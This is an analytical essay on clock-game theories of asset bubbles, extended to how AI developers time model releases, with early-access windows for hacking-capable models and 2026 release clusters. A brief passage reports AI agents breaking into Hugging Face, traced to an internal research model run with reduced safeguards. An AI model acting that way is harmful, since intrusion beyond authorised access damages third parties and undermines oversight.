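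In *Optimal Bubble Riding* (Tangpi and Wang, 2024), traders join the market at different times within an awareness window. Their trades move the price, and the bubble grows faster as more of them join. Each trader chooses how fast to buy or sell instead of selling everything at once. The bubble bursts when the average holding falls to a certain level, or sooner if an outside shock hits. Tangpi and Wang prove that an equilibrium exists in a very large market.

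Their awareness window differs from Abreu and Brunnermeier's, though, because the bubble starts at a fixed time 0 and everyone knows how the arrival times are distributed. A trader who joins late therefore knows roughly how many others have already joined. Traders still arrive at staggered times, but they don't have to guess when the bubble began, and that guess is the source of the synchronization problem.

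### A bubble that everyone knows about

In *Behavioral Aspects of Arbitrageurs in Timing Games of Bubbles and Crashes*, Matsushima (2012) goes further and removes the staggered signals, calling them a "rather ad hoc" assumption. All of his arbitrageurs, the professionals who could burst the bubble, know from the start that the price is too high and when the bubble must end. They can also see each other sell, so the first sale sets off a rush. But they don't know whether the others are rational. Each has a small chance of being behavioural, which here means that he never sells first but sells as soon as somebody else does.

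If it were certain that everyone was rational, backward induction from the final date would burst the bubble at once. A small doubt is enough to prevent this. The longer the price holds up, the more likely each arbitrageur thinks it is that the others are behavioural, and the less she fears that they will sell before her. So she waits, even if all the others are rational and waiting for the same reason.

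Suppose there are six arbitrageurs and three slots, the gap between the price and the true value grows by 2 percent a period, and the bubble must end by period 400. If each arbitrageur has a one in ten chance of being behavioural, Matsushima's formula implies that nobody sells in the first 55 periods. After that, the chance of a crash is a constant 4 percent a period, so the bubble typically lasts about another 25 periods. If the chance of being behavioural is only one in twenty, a rational arbitrageur may sell at the very start.

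The 4 percent comes from the same kind of balance as in the clock game with visible sales. Each arbitrageur faces a 3.3 percent chance per period that one of the other five sells first. If that happens, she has a 60 percent chance of missing the remaining slots and losing the whole gap. Her expected loss is therefore 2 percent of the gap per period, which equals her gain from waiting.

Matsushima's model still needs some irrational investors to keep pushing the price up, and it assumes that nobody can sell short (bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares). But it shows that a long bubble is not in itself evidence of staggered awareness, because doubts about other traders' rationality can also produce one, even when everyone heard the news at the same time.

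### Did the professionals know?

Evidence for a clock game in a real market would have to show that professionals knew the price was too high and that they learned this at different times. A record of who owned which shares does not establish either. *Why Bubbles Occur* discusses a 2019 study in which Robin Greenwood and colleagues searched American industries from 1928 to 2012 for cases where share prices had at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. They found 40, and in 21 of them prices fell by at least 40 percent within the next two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising, by 46 percent on average over the same period. Someone who bought into one of these booms might reasonably have believed the price was fair.

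#### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

In their 2004 paper *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel studied investors who were likely to recognize the bubble. American law requires institutions with more than $100 million in American shares to report their holdings every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel used the reports of 53 hedge fund managers, after leaving out 18 whose main business was mutual funds.

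The managers did not bet against technology shares as a group. In the autumn of 1999, the Nasdaq technology shares with the highest prices relative to sales made up about 30 percent of their reported holdings, compared with about 20 percent of the market. They also cut their holdings of individual shares before those shares fell. Brunnermeier and Nagel built an imaginary fund that copied the managers' holdings of these technology shares, and it did better than the group. In slides on the study, Brunnermeier concludes that the managers were aware of the bubble and that riding it for a while may have been rational.

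This is good evidence that the managers timed their trades well, but weaker evidence for a clock game. The reports are quarterly, so they cannot show whether managers sold one after another or all in the same week. They also leave out bets on a fall, which could have offset some of the technology holdings. On average, the managers together held less than 0.6 percent of a company's shares, far too little to be a critical mass on their own. Their good timing would also make sense if they had all known for years that prices were too high and were better than others at judging the mood of amateur investors.

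Two of the best-known managers made opposite mistakes. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares, and he closed his funds in March 2000, the month the bubble burst. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, stayed in too long. He said, "we thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Like traders in the bubble model, he knew that the bubble would burst but not when, though traders who don't fit the model might think the same way.

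#### A London bank in 1720

Shares of the South Sea Company, a British trading company that took over much of the national debt, rose about tenfold within months in 1720, then lost most of that value. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (2004), by Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth, studies the daily trades of Hoare's, a private London bank that bought and sold the shares during the bubble and made a profit of about £28,000.

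Temin and Voth argue that the bank knew South Sea shares were overpriced, citing among other evidence that it valued them well below the market price when it accepted them as security for loans. The bank's lending therefore shows what it believed while the bubble was still growing, which hedge fund reports cannot show. The partners also did not have to please outside clients, and Temin and Voth find that limits on short selling did not constrain the bank. They conclude that informed investors may attack a bubble only when some event lets them act together.

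But this is the record of a single trader. It can show that the bank waited after learning the price was too high, but not whether others learned earlier or later, or whether the bank waited because it was unsure when they had. Temin and Voth's conclusion also fits a market in which all the informed investors knew about the bubble and none wanted to act alone.

Isaac Newton's trades show how hard the timing was, even for someone who got out early. According to Brunnermeier's slides, Newton sold his shares in April 1720 for a profit of £3,500, later bought back in and lost £20,000. In the bubble model, a trader who has sold buys back only when she learns from a failed attack that the bubble is younger than she feared. Newton may simply have changed his mind as the price kept rising.

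#### Who sold at the peak?

In a 2011 paper, *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, John Griffin and three colleagues examined who bought technology shares as prices rose more than fivefold between 1997 and March 2000, and who sold afterwards. Institutions bought more than individuals on the way up. When prices turned in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought even more. According to Tangpi and Wang's account of the results, institutions began selling a share rapidly on the day it peaked. Griffin and his colleagues see this as support for Abreu and Brunnermeier.

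Amateurs bought what professionals sold, as in the model, but the timing fits less well. In the basic version, professionals leave one after another at a steady rate, so there should be no sudden rush at the peak. A rush fits better with versions in which traders see each other's sales or react to the same public event. It could also mean that institutions received the same news on the same day.

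Researchers can also identify a peak only afterwards, so a study organized around peaks could make it look as if institutions' selling caused the price to fall, even if they sold because it had already started falling. Harrison Hong and colleagues offered another explanation in 2006. Around the time the boom ended, rules that had kept insiders at technology companies from selling their shares were expiring, and the extra supply may have pushed prices down. If so, each company's share price should have fallen around the time its own restrictions ended, whereas a market-wide loss of confidence should have hit companies at about the same time.

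The end of the rise in share price is easier to explain for Nikola, a truck maker. In September 2020, an investment firm that had bet on a fall in Nikola's share price published a report accusing the company of misrepresenting its technology. Awaya and Krishna (2023), in *Rational Exuberance and Asset Bubbles*, write that the price fell by 36 percent within two days and never recovered. Abreu and Brunnermeier argued that other traders would have little reason to believe a trader with such a bet, but the Nikola case suggests that they will if the trader publishes evidence they can check. The fall is not an example of trivial news causing a crash, however, because the report concerned the company's true value.

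### Other reasons to hold an overpriced share

Several other theories also predict that informed investors will hold shares they consider overpriced.

Fund managers may be afraid of losing clients. A manager who stays out of a rising market looks worse than her rivals until the crash comes, and by then her clients may have left. Robertson's experience shows that this danger is real, and it gives a manager a reason to own about as many technology shares as her rivals do. But fear of losing clients doesn't obviously explain why hedge funds as a group held a larger proportion of technology shares than the market did, and it can't explain the behaviour of Hoare's, which was trading for itself.

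Investors may also buy overpriced assets because their lenders bear some of the losses. Suppose a trader borrows 100 to buy an asset that is equally likely to be worth 150 or 30, which averages 90. If it is worth 150, she makes 50. If it is worth 30, she hands it over and her lender loses 70. She is therefore glad to pay 100 for it. Doblas-Madrid and Lansing rule this out by requiring borrowers to repay their debts in full, so investors in their model ride bubbles only because they hope to sell in time.

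Limits on short selling make it difficult to bet against an overpriced share. This can explain why professionals fail to bring the price down, but not why they buy. An investor who expects a fall and cannot sell short can still avoid owning the shares, yet the hedge funds owned many. Brunnermeier also concludes in his slides that these limits are not enough to explain the funds' behaviour.

Professionals may buy because they expect amateurs to push the price higher. *Extrapolation and Bubbles* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2016) models investors who expect recent returns to continue. According to *Why Bubbles Occur*, rational traders in this model buy alongside these investors early in the boom and leave later. They need a good understanding of what other people will do, but no private signal.

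Finally, investors may disagree about what the news means. Brunnermeier gives an example with two investors, here called Anna and Ben. A share will eventually pay 100, 50 or nothing, and they agree that the next piece of news is equally likely to be good or bad. After good news the share will pay 100 or 50. Anna puts the chance of 100 at 80 percent, so she would value the share at 90, while Ben puts it at 50 percent and would value the share at 75. After bad news the share will pay 50 or nothing, and Ben would value it at 25, more than Anna's 10.

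Today, both think the share will pay 50 on average. But whoever owns it can sell it to Anna for 90 after good news or to Ben for 25 after bad news, for an average of 57.5. Both are therefore willing to pay 57.5 for it today, as long as neither can sell short. Neither has any private information, and each knows exactly what the other thinks.

The evidence fits an older theory less well. In that theory, a bubble can survive among rational investors with the same information only if it might last forever. If this explained housing booms, the price of a house lease lasting several hundred years should not include a bubble, because the lease eventually expires. Stefano Giglio and colleagues found in 2016 that such leases in Britain and Singapore sold for the same price as similar houses owned outright, even during the boom of the mid-2000s. This finding doesn't count against clock games, because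 their bubbles always end.

The table lists data that could tell the remaining explanations apart.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Staggered private awareness | Traders sell in roughly the order in which they learned that the price was too high, after similar waits |
| Fear of losing clients | Managers whose clients can leave quickly hold more overpriced shares than people trading their own money |
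| Passing losses to others | Holdings are larger where lenders or clients bear the losses, and some of the gambles pay off without a crash |
| Limits on short selling | Overpricing is concentrated in shares that are hard to borrow, and informed investors own few of them |
| Amateurs who expect past returns to continue | Trading volume rises with past returns, and professionals leave together when returns slow |
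| Disagreement about news | Shares pass to whoever is currently most optimistic, and the owners do not think they are overpaying |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Testing for staggered awareness requires dated records of what many individual traders believed, along with their daily trades. Hoare's loan terms are a rare example of a dated record of beliefs, and Griffin's data resemble the trading records. Internal messages that courts or regulators obtain after a crash could supply both for a modern market.

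A change in disclosure rules would offer another test. The clock game predicts that bubbles would end sooner if regulators made large investors report their trades within days instead of months, because each sale would warn other investors. But if managers ride bubbles because they fear losing clients, faster reporting would give them no reason to sell sooner, and might lead them to hold longer, since clients could compare managers more often.

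### Currencies and banks

Economists have applied the same reasoning to other assets that people want to hold until just before a collapse. In the standard theory of currency crises, a central bank defends a fixed exchange rate by spending its reserves of foreign money. Everyone knows how large the reserves are, so speculators can work out when to attack, and the exchange rate does not jump when they do. Gara Minguez-Afonso showed in 2007 that the fixed rate ends in a sudden devaluation if speculators are unsure how long the central bank will defend it and so lack common knowledge. Zhiguo He and Asaf Manela's 2016 paper on bank runs studies depositors who hear, at different times, a rumour that their bank may be short of cash. Deposits earn interest, so depositors would like to withdraw just before the bank runs out, and they may look for more information first. Those who learn little may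 wait for a while. This search can cause a run on a sound bank. He and Manela find that public information about the bank's solvency can reduce the danger, because depositors then put less effort into finding out for themselves how much cash it has left.

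## Does an AI developer deciding when to release face a clock game?

A product launch was one of the first examples of a clock game, although releasing an AI model fits less obviously than holding shares, currencies or bank deposits, which reward people for holding on until just before a collapse. In their slides, Brunnermeier and Morgan begin with a firm that has a new high-tech product. Waiting makes the product cheaper to produce, but waiting too long lets a rival in. The table gives the closest AI counterpart to each part of the game.

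| Part of the clock game | In the six-trader experiment | Closest counterpart among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe moment | The price passes the true value | A technique works, customers want it, or the public will tolerate it |
| Private signal | A message that is always correct | A company's own test results |
| Awareness window | 50 or 90 periods | The months between the first developer being ready and the last |
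| Gain from waiting | The price rises 2 percent a period | A better and safer model |
| Slots | Three for six traders | Early customers, or a place as the industry standard |
| End of the game | Late traders get only the true value | Rivals take the market, a new law, or a disaster |
| Move | One sale, with no way back | One release among many |

### One ripe moment, or one for each developer?

A trader learns from her message that the price is too high. Because the same event triggers every trader's message, she also learns that the others have heard already or will hear soon. If each trader were waiting for a different event, she would learn nothing about the others from her own message.

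AI developers may share some ripe moments, but they often learn of them together. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, under a licence that let anyone use it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that this put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any one American laboratory. Every developer also learned of the release on the same day. When a public event starts all the clocks at once, the theory predicts almost no waiting.

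Each company's progress is private, and each finishes training and testing on its own schedule. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) study a game of this kind in *Researcher's Dilemma*. Researchers make breakthroughs privately and choose how long to let an idea mature before disclosing it. With two similar researchers, the game has only one equilibrium.

A simple case shows how this differs from a clock game. Suppose a rival laboratory has a 5 percent chance each week of making its breakthrough, however long it has been trying, and then always spends the same time polishing. Once the race is well under way, the chance that it publishes in the next week is also 5 percent. If the second to publish gets nothing, a laboratory should keep improving its idea as long as another week adds more than 5 percent to its value. Making its own breakthrough does not change the rival's chance of publishing.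 If rivals made breakthroughs twice as fast, the threshold for continuing would rise to 10 percent and everyone would publish less finished work.

AI development probably lies somewhere between the two games. Developers buy similar chips, hire each other's staff and read the same papers, so a company that has just finished a model has some reason to think its rivals are close to finishing theirs. The more strongly their finishing dates are correlated, the more the situation resembles a clock game.

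### How far apart are the developers?

The best available measure of the distance between developers is the lag between open-weight and closed models. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. According to Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months.

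If this lag approximates the awareness window, the window has shrunk by about a third, and the theory predicts that developers will hold back for less time. However, the evidence covers only cyber skills, and the institute has not published a model-by-model breakdown of the 2025 figures. The lag is also measured between release dates, and a follower may have had its model ready for some time before releasing it.

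The lag also shows that developers know roughly where they stand. A trader cannot tell whether she heard first or last, but a company that has matched a competitor's five-month-old model knows that it is behind. Only the few companies at the front face something like the trader's uncertainty, because they can see each other's released models but not the ones still in testing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this uncertainty with two competing firms, each of which sees the other's internal progress only after a fixed delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds.

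Developers also differ from traders in how they can respond when someone else moves. Any trader can join a rush, even before she receives a signal, but a developer cannot release a model it has not finished.

### What does waiting earn, and for whom?

In a bubble, the price rises while traders wait, but a developer that holds back a finished model loses sales. Suppose a model would earn 100 a month until a better one replaces it six months from now, regardless of when the first is released. Releasing now earns 600. A month's delay leaves only five months of sales, so the extra work would have to raise monthly sales by 20 percent, to 120, to break even. If the replacement were a year away, the required increase would be about 9 percent.

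A similar condition applies in the clock game. Players wait only if the gain from waiting, g, exceeds λ, the chance that a ripe moment arrives in any period. If ripe moments came about once a year, λ would be about 8 percent a month, and a developer would hold back a model only if the value of the unreleased model grew faster than that.

Testing can also save the developer money by preventing an expensive failure. If another month of tests costs a month of sales and cuts the risk of such a failure from 10 percent to 5 percent, the company gains from the delay only if the failure would cost it more than 20 months of sales.

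Much of the benefit of delaying an AI release goes to other people, whereas a trader in a clock game has reason to wait even if she cares only about her own profit. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used it to find and fix 271 security flaws before the public release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) puts this at about ten times the number found with the previous model. The fixes protected Firefox users, though Anthropic may also have gained in reputation.

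### Are there slots, and who is hit by the crash?

In the six-trader game, the fourth trader to sell gets no more than one who never tried to sell. Late AI models do better than that, because a much cheaper model has something to offer even if it arrives months late. Commey reports AI Security Institute estimates that, at advertised prices, one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In line with this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit falls gradually as its rival advances, with no sudden drop.

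Setting a standard is a better candidate for a scarce slot. Commey lists this among the reasons a company might release a model openly, since other firms then build their products around it. There is room for only a few standards, and once customers have settled on one, a later company may find it hard to replace. Revenue could show whether this happens only if companies reported it for each model, because a company's total can keep growing with the market even after it loses its place.

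The theory also requires a crash that spares those who moved early. A law could cause such a crash if it banned new models with some dangerous ability but left existing ones on sale. If it banned existing models too, nobody would have a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster that firms fear ends both firms' profits, including the leader's.

An unreleased model can also do damage. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI investigated and found that the main cause was an internal research model it was running with reduced safeguards. A trader harms nobody by holding on to her shares, but a developer can cause an incident, and perhaps bring on new rules, with a model it has not released.

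### Can a developer take a release back?

Brunnermeier and Morgan's players move once and cannot return. This fits open-weight models well, because their developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor its use, cut off a customer or withdraw it altogether. But by then someone may already have used the model for an attack, or trained another model on its answers.

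Many releases are partial. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service and published the weights 11 days later. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so many people who could download the model could not run it. A developer can therefore release a model in stages and watch what happens after each one.

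A game can still be a clock game if players can reverse their moves. Abreu and Brunnermeier let their traders buy back after selling, and the bubble still lasts. The more important difference is that a developer releases one model after another, whereas traders in a clock game have no later round in which to punish anyone. A company that would gain by rushing this year has to consider how its rivals will respond next year. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to go slowly now.

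Irreversible releases also tend to come from companies that fit a clock game poorly. Open-weight developers mostly trail, so they have the least doubt about their place in the queue. The leaders have the most doubt, but they mostly offer hosted models, which they can withdraw.

### What if the signal is wrong?

Messages in a clock game are always true, but a developer has to judge its model's safety from tests that can miss problems. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement.

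Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65 percent. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, can arise even if no developer is greedy or reckless, because the outcome depends on whichever developer is most optimistic.

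The 41 percent figure applies if the developers make their mistakes independently. If they rely on the same tests, a flaw in one of those tests can mislead them all. Suppose such a flaw misleads all five 5 percent of the time, and independent errors bring each developer's error rate to 10 percent. The chance of at least one release is then about 28 percent. If all their errors came from shared tests, the chance would be only 10 percent, but all five would release whenever the tests misled them.

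An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that the curse is worst for steps that are only somewhat harmful. Each person's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time, and at least one of five does so 58 percent of the time. If the true value is −2, the figure for five people falls to 11 percent.

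People who know about the curse can demand stronger evidence before they act. The working paper finds that when steps are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary as much as the errors do, four people do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1. At a true value of −1, this cuts the chance that someone mistakenly takes the step from 50 percent to 9 percent. A step with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time, because only one of the four has to be convinced.

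Competition complicates this correction. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, studies two rivals who each want to invest first in a risky project and get separate, fallible evidence about it. Whoever is ready to invest first has to wonder whether the other has held back because of bad news, so the rivals wait for more evidence when news is more likely to stay private. False signals can lengthen the wait as well as cause premature moves. But an AI company can learn less from a rival's silence, because the rival may not have finished its model.

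False signals also make the first move less informative. In a clock game, the first sale proves that the ripe moment has passed, but the first release of a risky model may show only which developer was the most optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people hold back from acting alone by enough to cancel the curse. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that they concede history does not support the principle. The objection weakens the case for treating every lone AI release as a mistake, but it does not change the 41 percent figure, because that figure applies only when the model is dangerous.

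### Formal models of release timing

#### One laboratory and a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* describes a single laboratory deciding when to release a new model that helps both people who defend software and people who attack it. The laboratory can release the model to everyone at once, keep it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before the public. The two sides then race over each security flaw. An attacker must find the flaw and write a program to exploit it, or work backwards from a published fix. A defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users then take about nine weeks to install.

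Landolt and colleagues estimated the chance that each step succeeds in a given week using a panel of five security experts, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and working from published test results. The panel put the weekly chance of writing a working exploit at 14 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 percent for its successor, Mythos Preview.

The average number of weeks each step takes is 1 divided by its weekly chance. These averages show why the order of access matters if attackers do not use the published fix.

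| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks until the attacker is ready | Weeks until the defender ships a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving the better model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three, but if only the defender has it, the fix comes out first.

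In the full game, with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is to give defenders 24 weeks of early access. This cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates at random, early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The 24-week length of the window is much less certain than the advantage of releasing to defenders first. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The length also depends on the laboratory's loss from delay, which Landolt and colleagues chose from a range because no public data exist. They also assume that the laboratory gives defenders' losses the same weight as its own. On their scale, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw, the 24-week window reduces defenders' losses by about 3.5 and increases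 the laboratory's by 1.2. A laboratory that gave defenders' losses only a third of that weight would not choose the 24-week window, though it might choose a shorter one.

In this model, no other laboratory can undermine the window, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition for future work. But 24 weeks is about five and a half months, the middle of the AI Security Institute's range for how long open-weight models take to catch up. By the time the window ended, attackers might well have a comparable model from another source.

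#### Who does withholding delay?

In Commey's 2026 model, attackers and defenders who are refused an AI model may get a substitute by other means, such as theft or a foreign release. If skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the AI model gives the attackers an advantage. Even then, release is not necessarily better, because an open model also reaches many less skilled attackers who could not have found a substitute.

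For an early-access window, Commey works out the chance that a defender puts protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of d per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of a per year, and the window lasts W years, the chance is

[d / (d + a)] × (1 − e^(−(d + a)W)).

In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average (d = 2.5) and attackers a little over a year (a = 0.95). With Landolt and colleagues' window of 24 weeks, the chance that defenders finish within the window and before attackers get a substitute is 58 percent. If attackers needed only five and a half months on average, it would be 47 percent. Commey warns that the lag between releases differs from the time an attacker needs to get a substitute, so the 47 percent figure is only an illustration.

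Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards are best in 44 percent of them, an early-access window followed by open weights in 31 percent, hosted-only access in 18 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Hosted-only access is best in 8 percent of cases when the range is narrow and 32 percent when it is wide.

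In this model, other developers are only one source of substitutes, which arrive at a constant rate. Unlike rivals in a clock game, these developers do not base their plans on the laboratory's, so the laboratory can release early or late without changing what anyone else does.

#### Two firms that decide when to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models AI competition as a timing game, but its players choose when to stop developing, not when to release. The more advanced the technology, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the firms can see each other stop, neither goes past the point where, if its rival stood still, further progress would raise its profits at a rate no higher than the risk of disaster. This is much like the traders' condition for selling when a crash destroys everything. But a trader who sells before the others escapes the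 crash, whereas a firm that stops is still exposed to the risk its rival creates.

Each firm prefers to stop only if the other does too. When firms learn of a stop only after a delay, each would like to stop second, which makes the game a war of attrition. Both firms also know how the risk grows, so neither is waiting for a private signal.

No published model appears to combine several developers, a decision about when to release, and private signals that reach the developers at different times, though a brief search could have missed one.

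### How far does the analogy go?

The analogy works best for early-access windows. Suppose five companies each have a finished model that is very good at breaking into software, and each has given it only to defenders so far. No company knows how many of the others have reached this point. Each week they wait, defenders can fix more flaws. Once one company releases its model to the public, attackers can use it too, and the other companies' windows lose most of their value.

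This is close to a clock game with a single slot, and such games end early. With one slot instead of three, the six traders in the experiment would wait about 2 periods after their messages instead of 23. The unilateralist's curse adds to the problem, because the company that releases first may be the one that most underestimated the danger.

But a company in this example that opens its model a day after the first can still sell it. The defenders lose their head start, and the company shares that loss only to the extent that it cares about them or they pay it. A trader, by contrast, waits for her own profit, which grows every period and disappears if she is late.

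Without that profit, a company releases as soon as its model is ready, whatever it believes about its rivals. Quick releases are poor evidence for a clock game, because an ordinary race would produce them too. A more distinctive sign would be developers holding finished models back for longer when they know less about when their rivals became ready. Testing for this would require knowing when each model was ready, which companies have good reason to keep to themselves.

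## Do early AI releases set off others?

Everyone can see when a company released a model, but only the company knows when the model was ready. Release dates alone cannot prove a release cascade, because at least one developer must have released sooner than it had planned in response to a rival's release. The best evidence would be an insider's account of a company changing its release date. Such an account exists for ChatGPT, but in that case no rival had released yet.

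### ChatGPT, Bard and Bing

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had nearly finished testing its language model GPT-4 and planned to release it early the next year, along with a few chatbots. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, which draws on people with knowledge of the company, top executives then changed their minds. Some worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback for improving the new one. So OpenAI updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of its 2020 model GPT-3, and launched it as ChatGPT 13 days later, on 30 November.

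OpenAI was trying to preempt a release it feared rather than reacting to one it had seen. Fear of rivals was not its only motive. OODA Loop, citing an interview with OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, reports that the executives spent a whole meeting debating whether the chatbot was worth their time, and that chief executive Sam Altman favoured just trying it. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that "none of us were that enamored by it". These recollections fit a small experiment at least as well as a race against rivals.

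The fear may still have been justified. According to Dev Technosys's marketing blog, a weak source, Anthropic had already built a comparable system and chosen to keep it private. If so, OpenAI hurried to beat a company that had decided not to compete yet. When a developer holds back in secret, its rivals still feel pressure to release because they don't know it is waiting.

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT almost certainly influenced both announcements, but the one-day gap between them is weak evidence that Google and Microsoft influenced each other. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and had its own reasons to build on OpenAI's models. A company can bring an announcement forward much more easily than a product, and Google at first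 gave only testers access to Bard, opening it to the public on 21 March.

ChatGPT's success also showed Google that people wanted a chatbot. That would have been a reason to release one even if there had been room for every company, so Google's response is not clear evidence of a rush for a limited number of places in the market.

### Close releases in 2026

By 2026 developers were releasing models so often that two releases commonly came close together. The table lists the pairs that drew the most attention, along with the November releases.

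| Date in 2026 | Releases | What is known about the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Minutes apart |
| 1 and 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), then GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI had discussed Astra publicly since August |
| 22 September | New models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Same day |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | One day before Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors |
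| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | May have come out before Fable 5.2 |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Two days after the date given for Carbon |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | One day before OpenAI's release |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Astra was reportedly in use by 2 November |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | One day after OpenAI's release |

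Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out within minutes of each other in February, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) calls them "dueling models". Neither company could have built or tested a model in that time, so both models must have been ready beforehand. One company could have learned of the other's date and picked the same day, but neither has said so.

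OpenAI's launch of Astra on 3 September does not look like a simple reaction to Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 two days earlier. OpenAI had named Astra as an upcoming model on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it described the safeguards for Astra's release in *Path to Astra* on the day Fable 5.1 came out. The launch was therefore already well under way. Anthropic had more opportunity to react, since it could have brought Fable 5.1 forward after reading about Astra in August. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), covers price, research and safeguards and contains no evidence that Anthropic did so.

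Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cheaper and more powerful models on the same day. Campbell (2026) remarked in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* that the companies were supposed to be slowing down.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three big American developers released new flagships within ten days that month, and that OpenAI "answered" the others with GPT-6.2. But OpenAI seems to have had the model already. On 2 November, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) described a user's billing record from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 19.8 percent of the traffic. The article relies on leaks, and it gave the number of Anthropic's next model as 5.5 instead of 5.2. If the leak about OpenAI was right, Anthropic's launch could have shifted the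 release of GPT-6.2 by days but cannot have prompted OpenAI to build it.

It isn't certain whether Google or Anthropic released first. TecAdmin dates Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, the day after Fable 5.2. But 凤凰网 reported that Carbon had taken first place in the rankings some days before 2 November, and TecAdmin notes that Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 includes a score for Carbon. Google may have offered an early version before the date TecAdmin lists, in which case Anthropic released second.

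Prices match more closely than release dates do. Anthropic cut its price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. This may be a coincidence, but quick reactions to a rival are likely to appear first in prices, because a company can change a price overnight but needs months to train a model.

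### How many close releases would chance produce?

Suppose five developers each release a model every 60 days on average, at random and independently. After any one release, the other four together average one release every 15 days. The chance that at least one of them releases a model within two days is therefore 1 − e^(−2/15), or 12.5 percent. Within a week, it is 37 percent.

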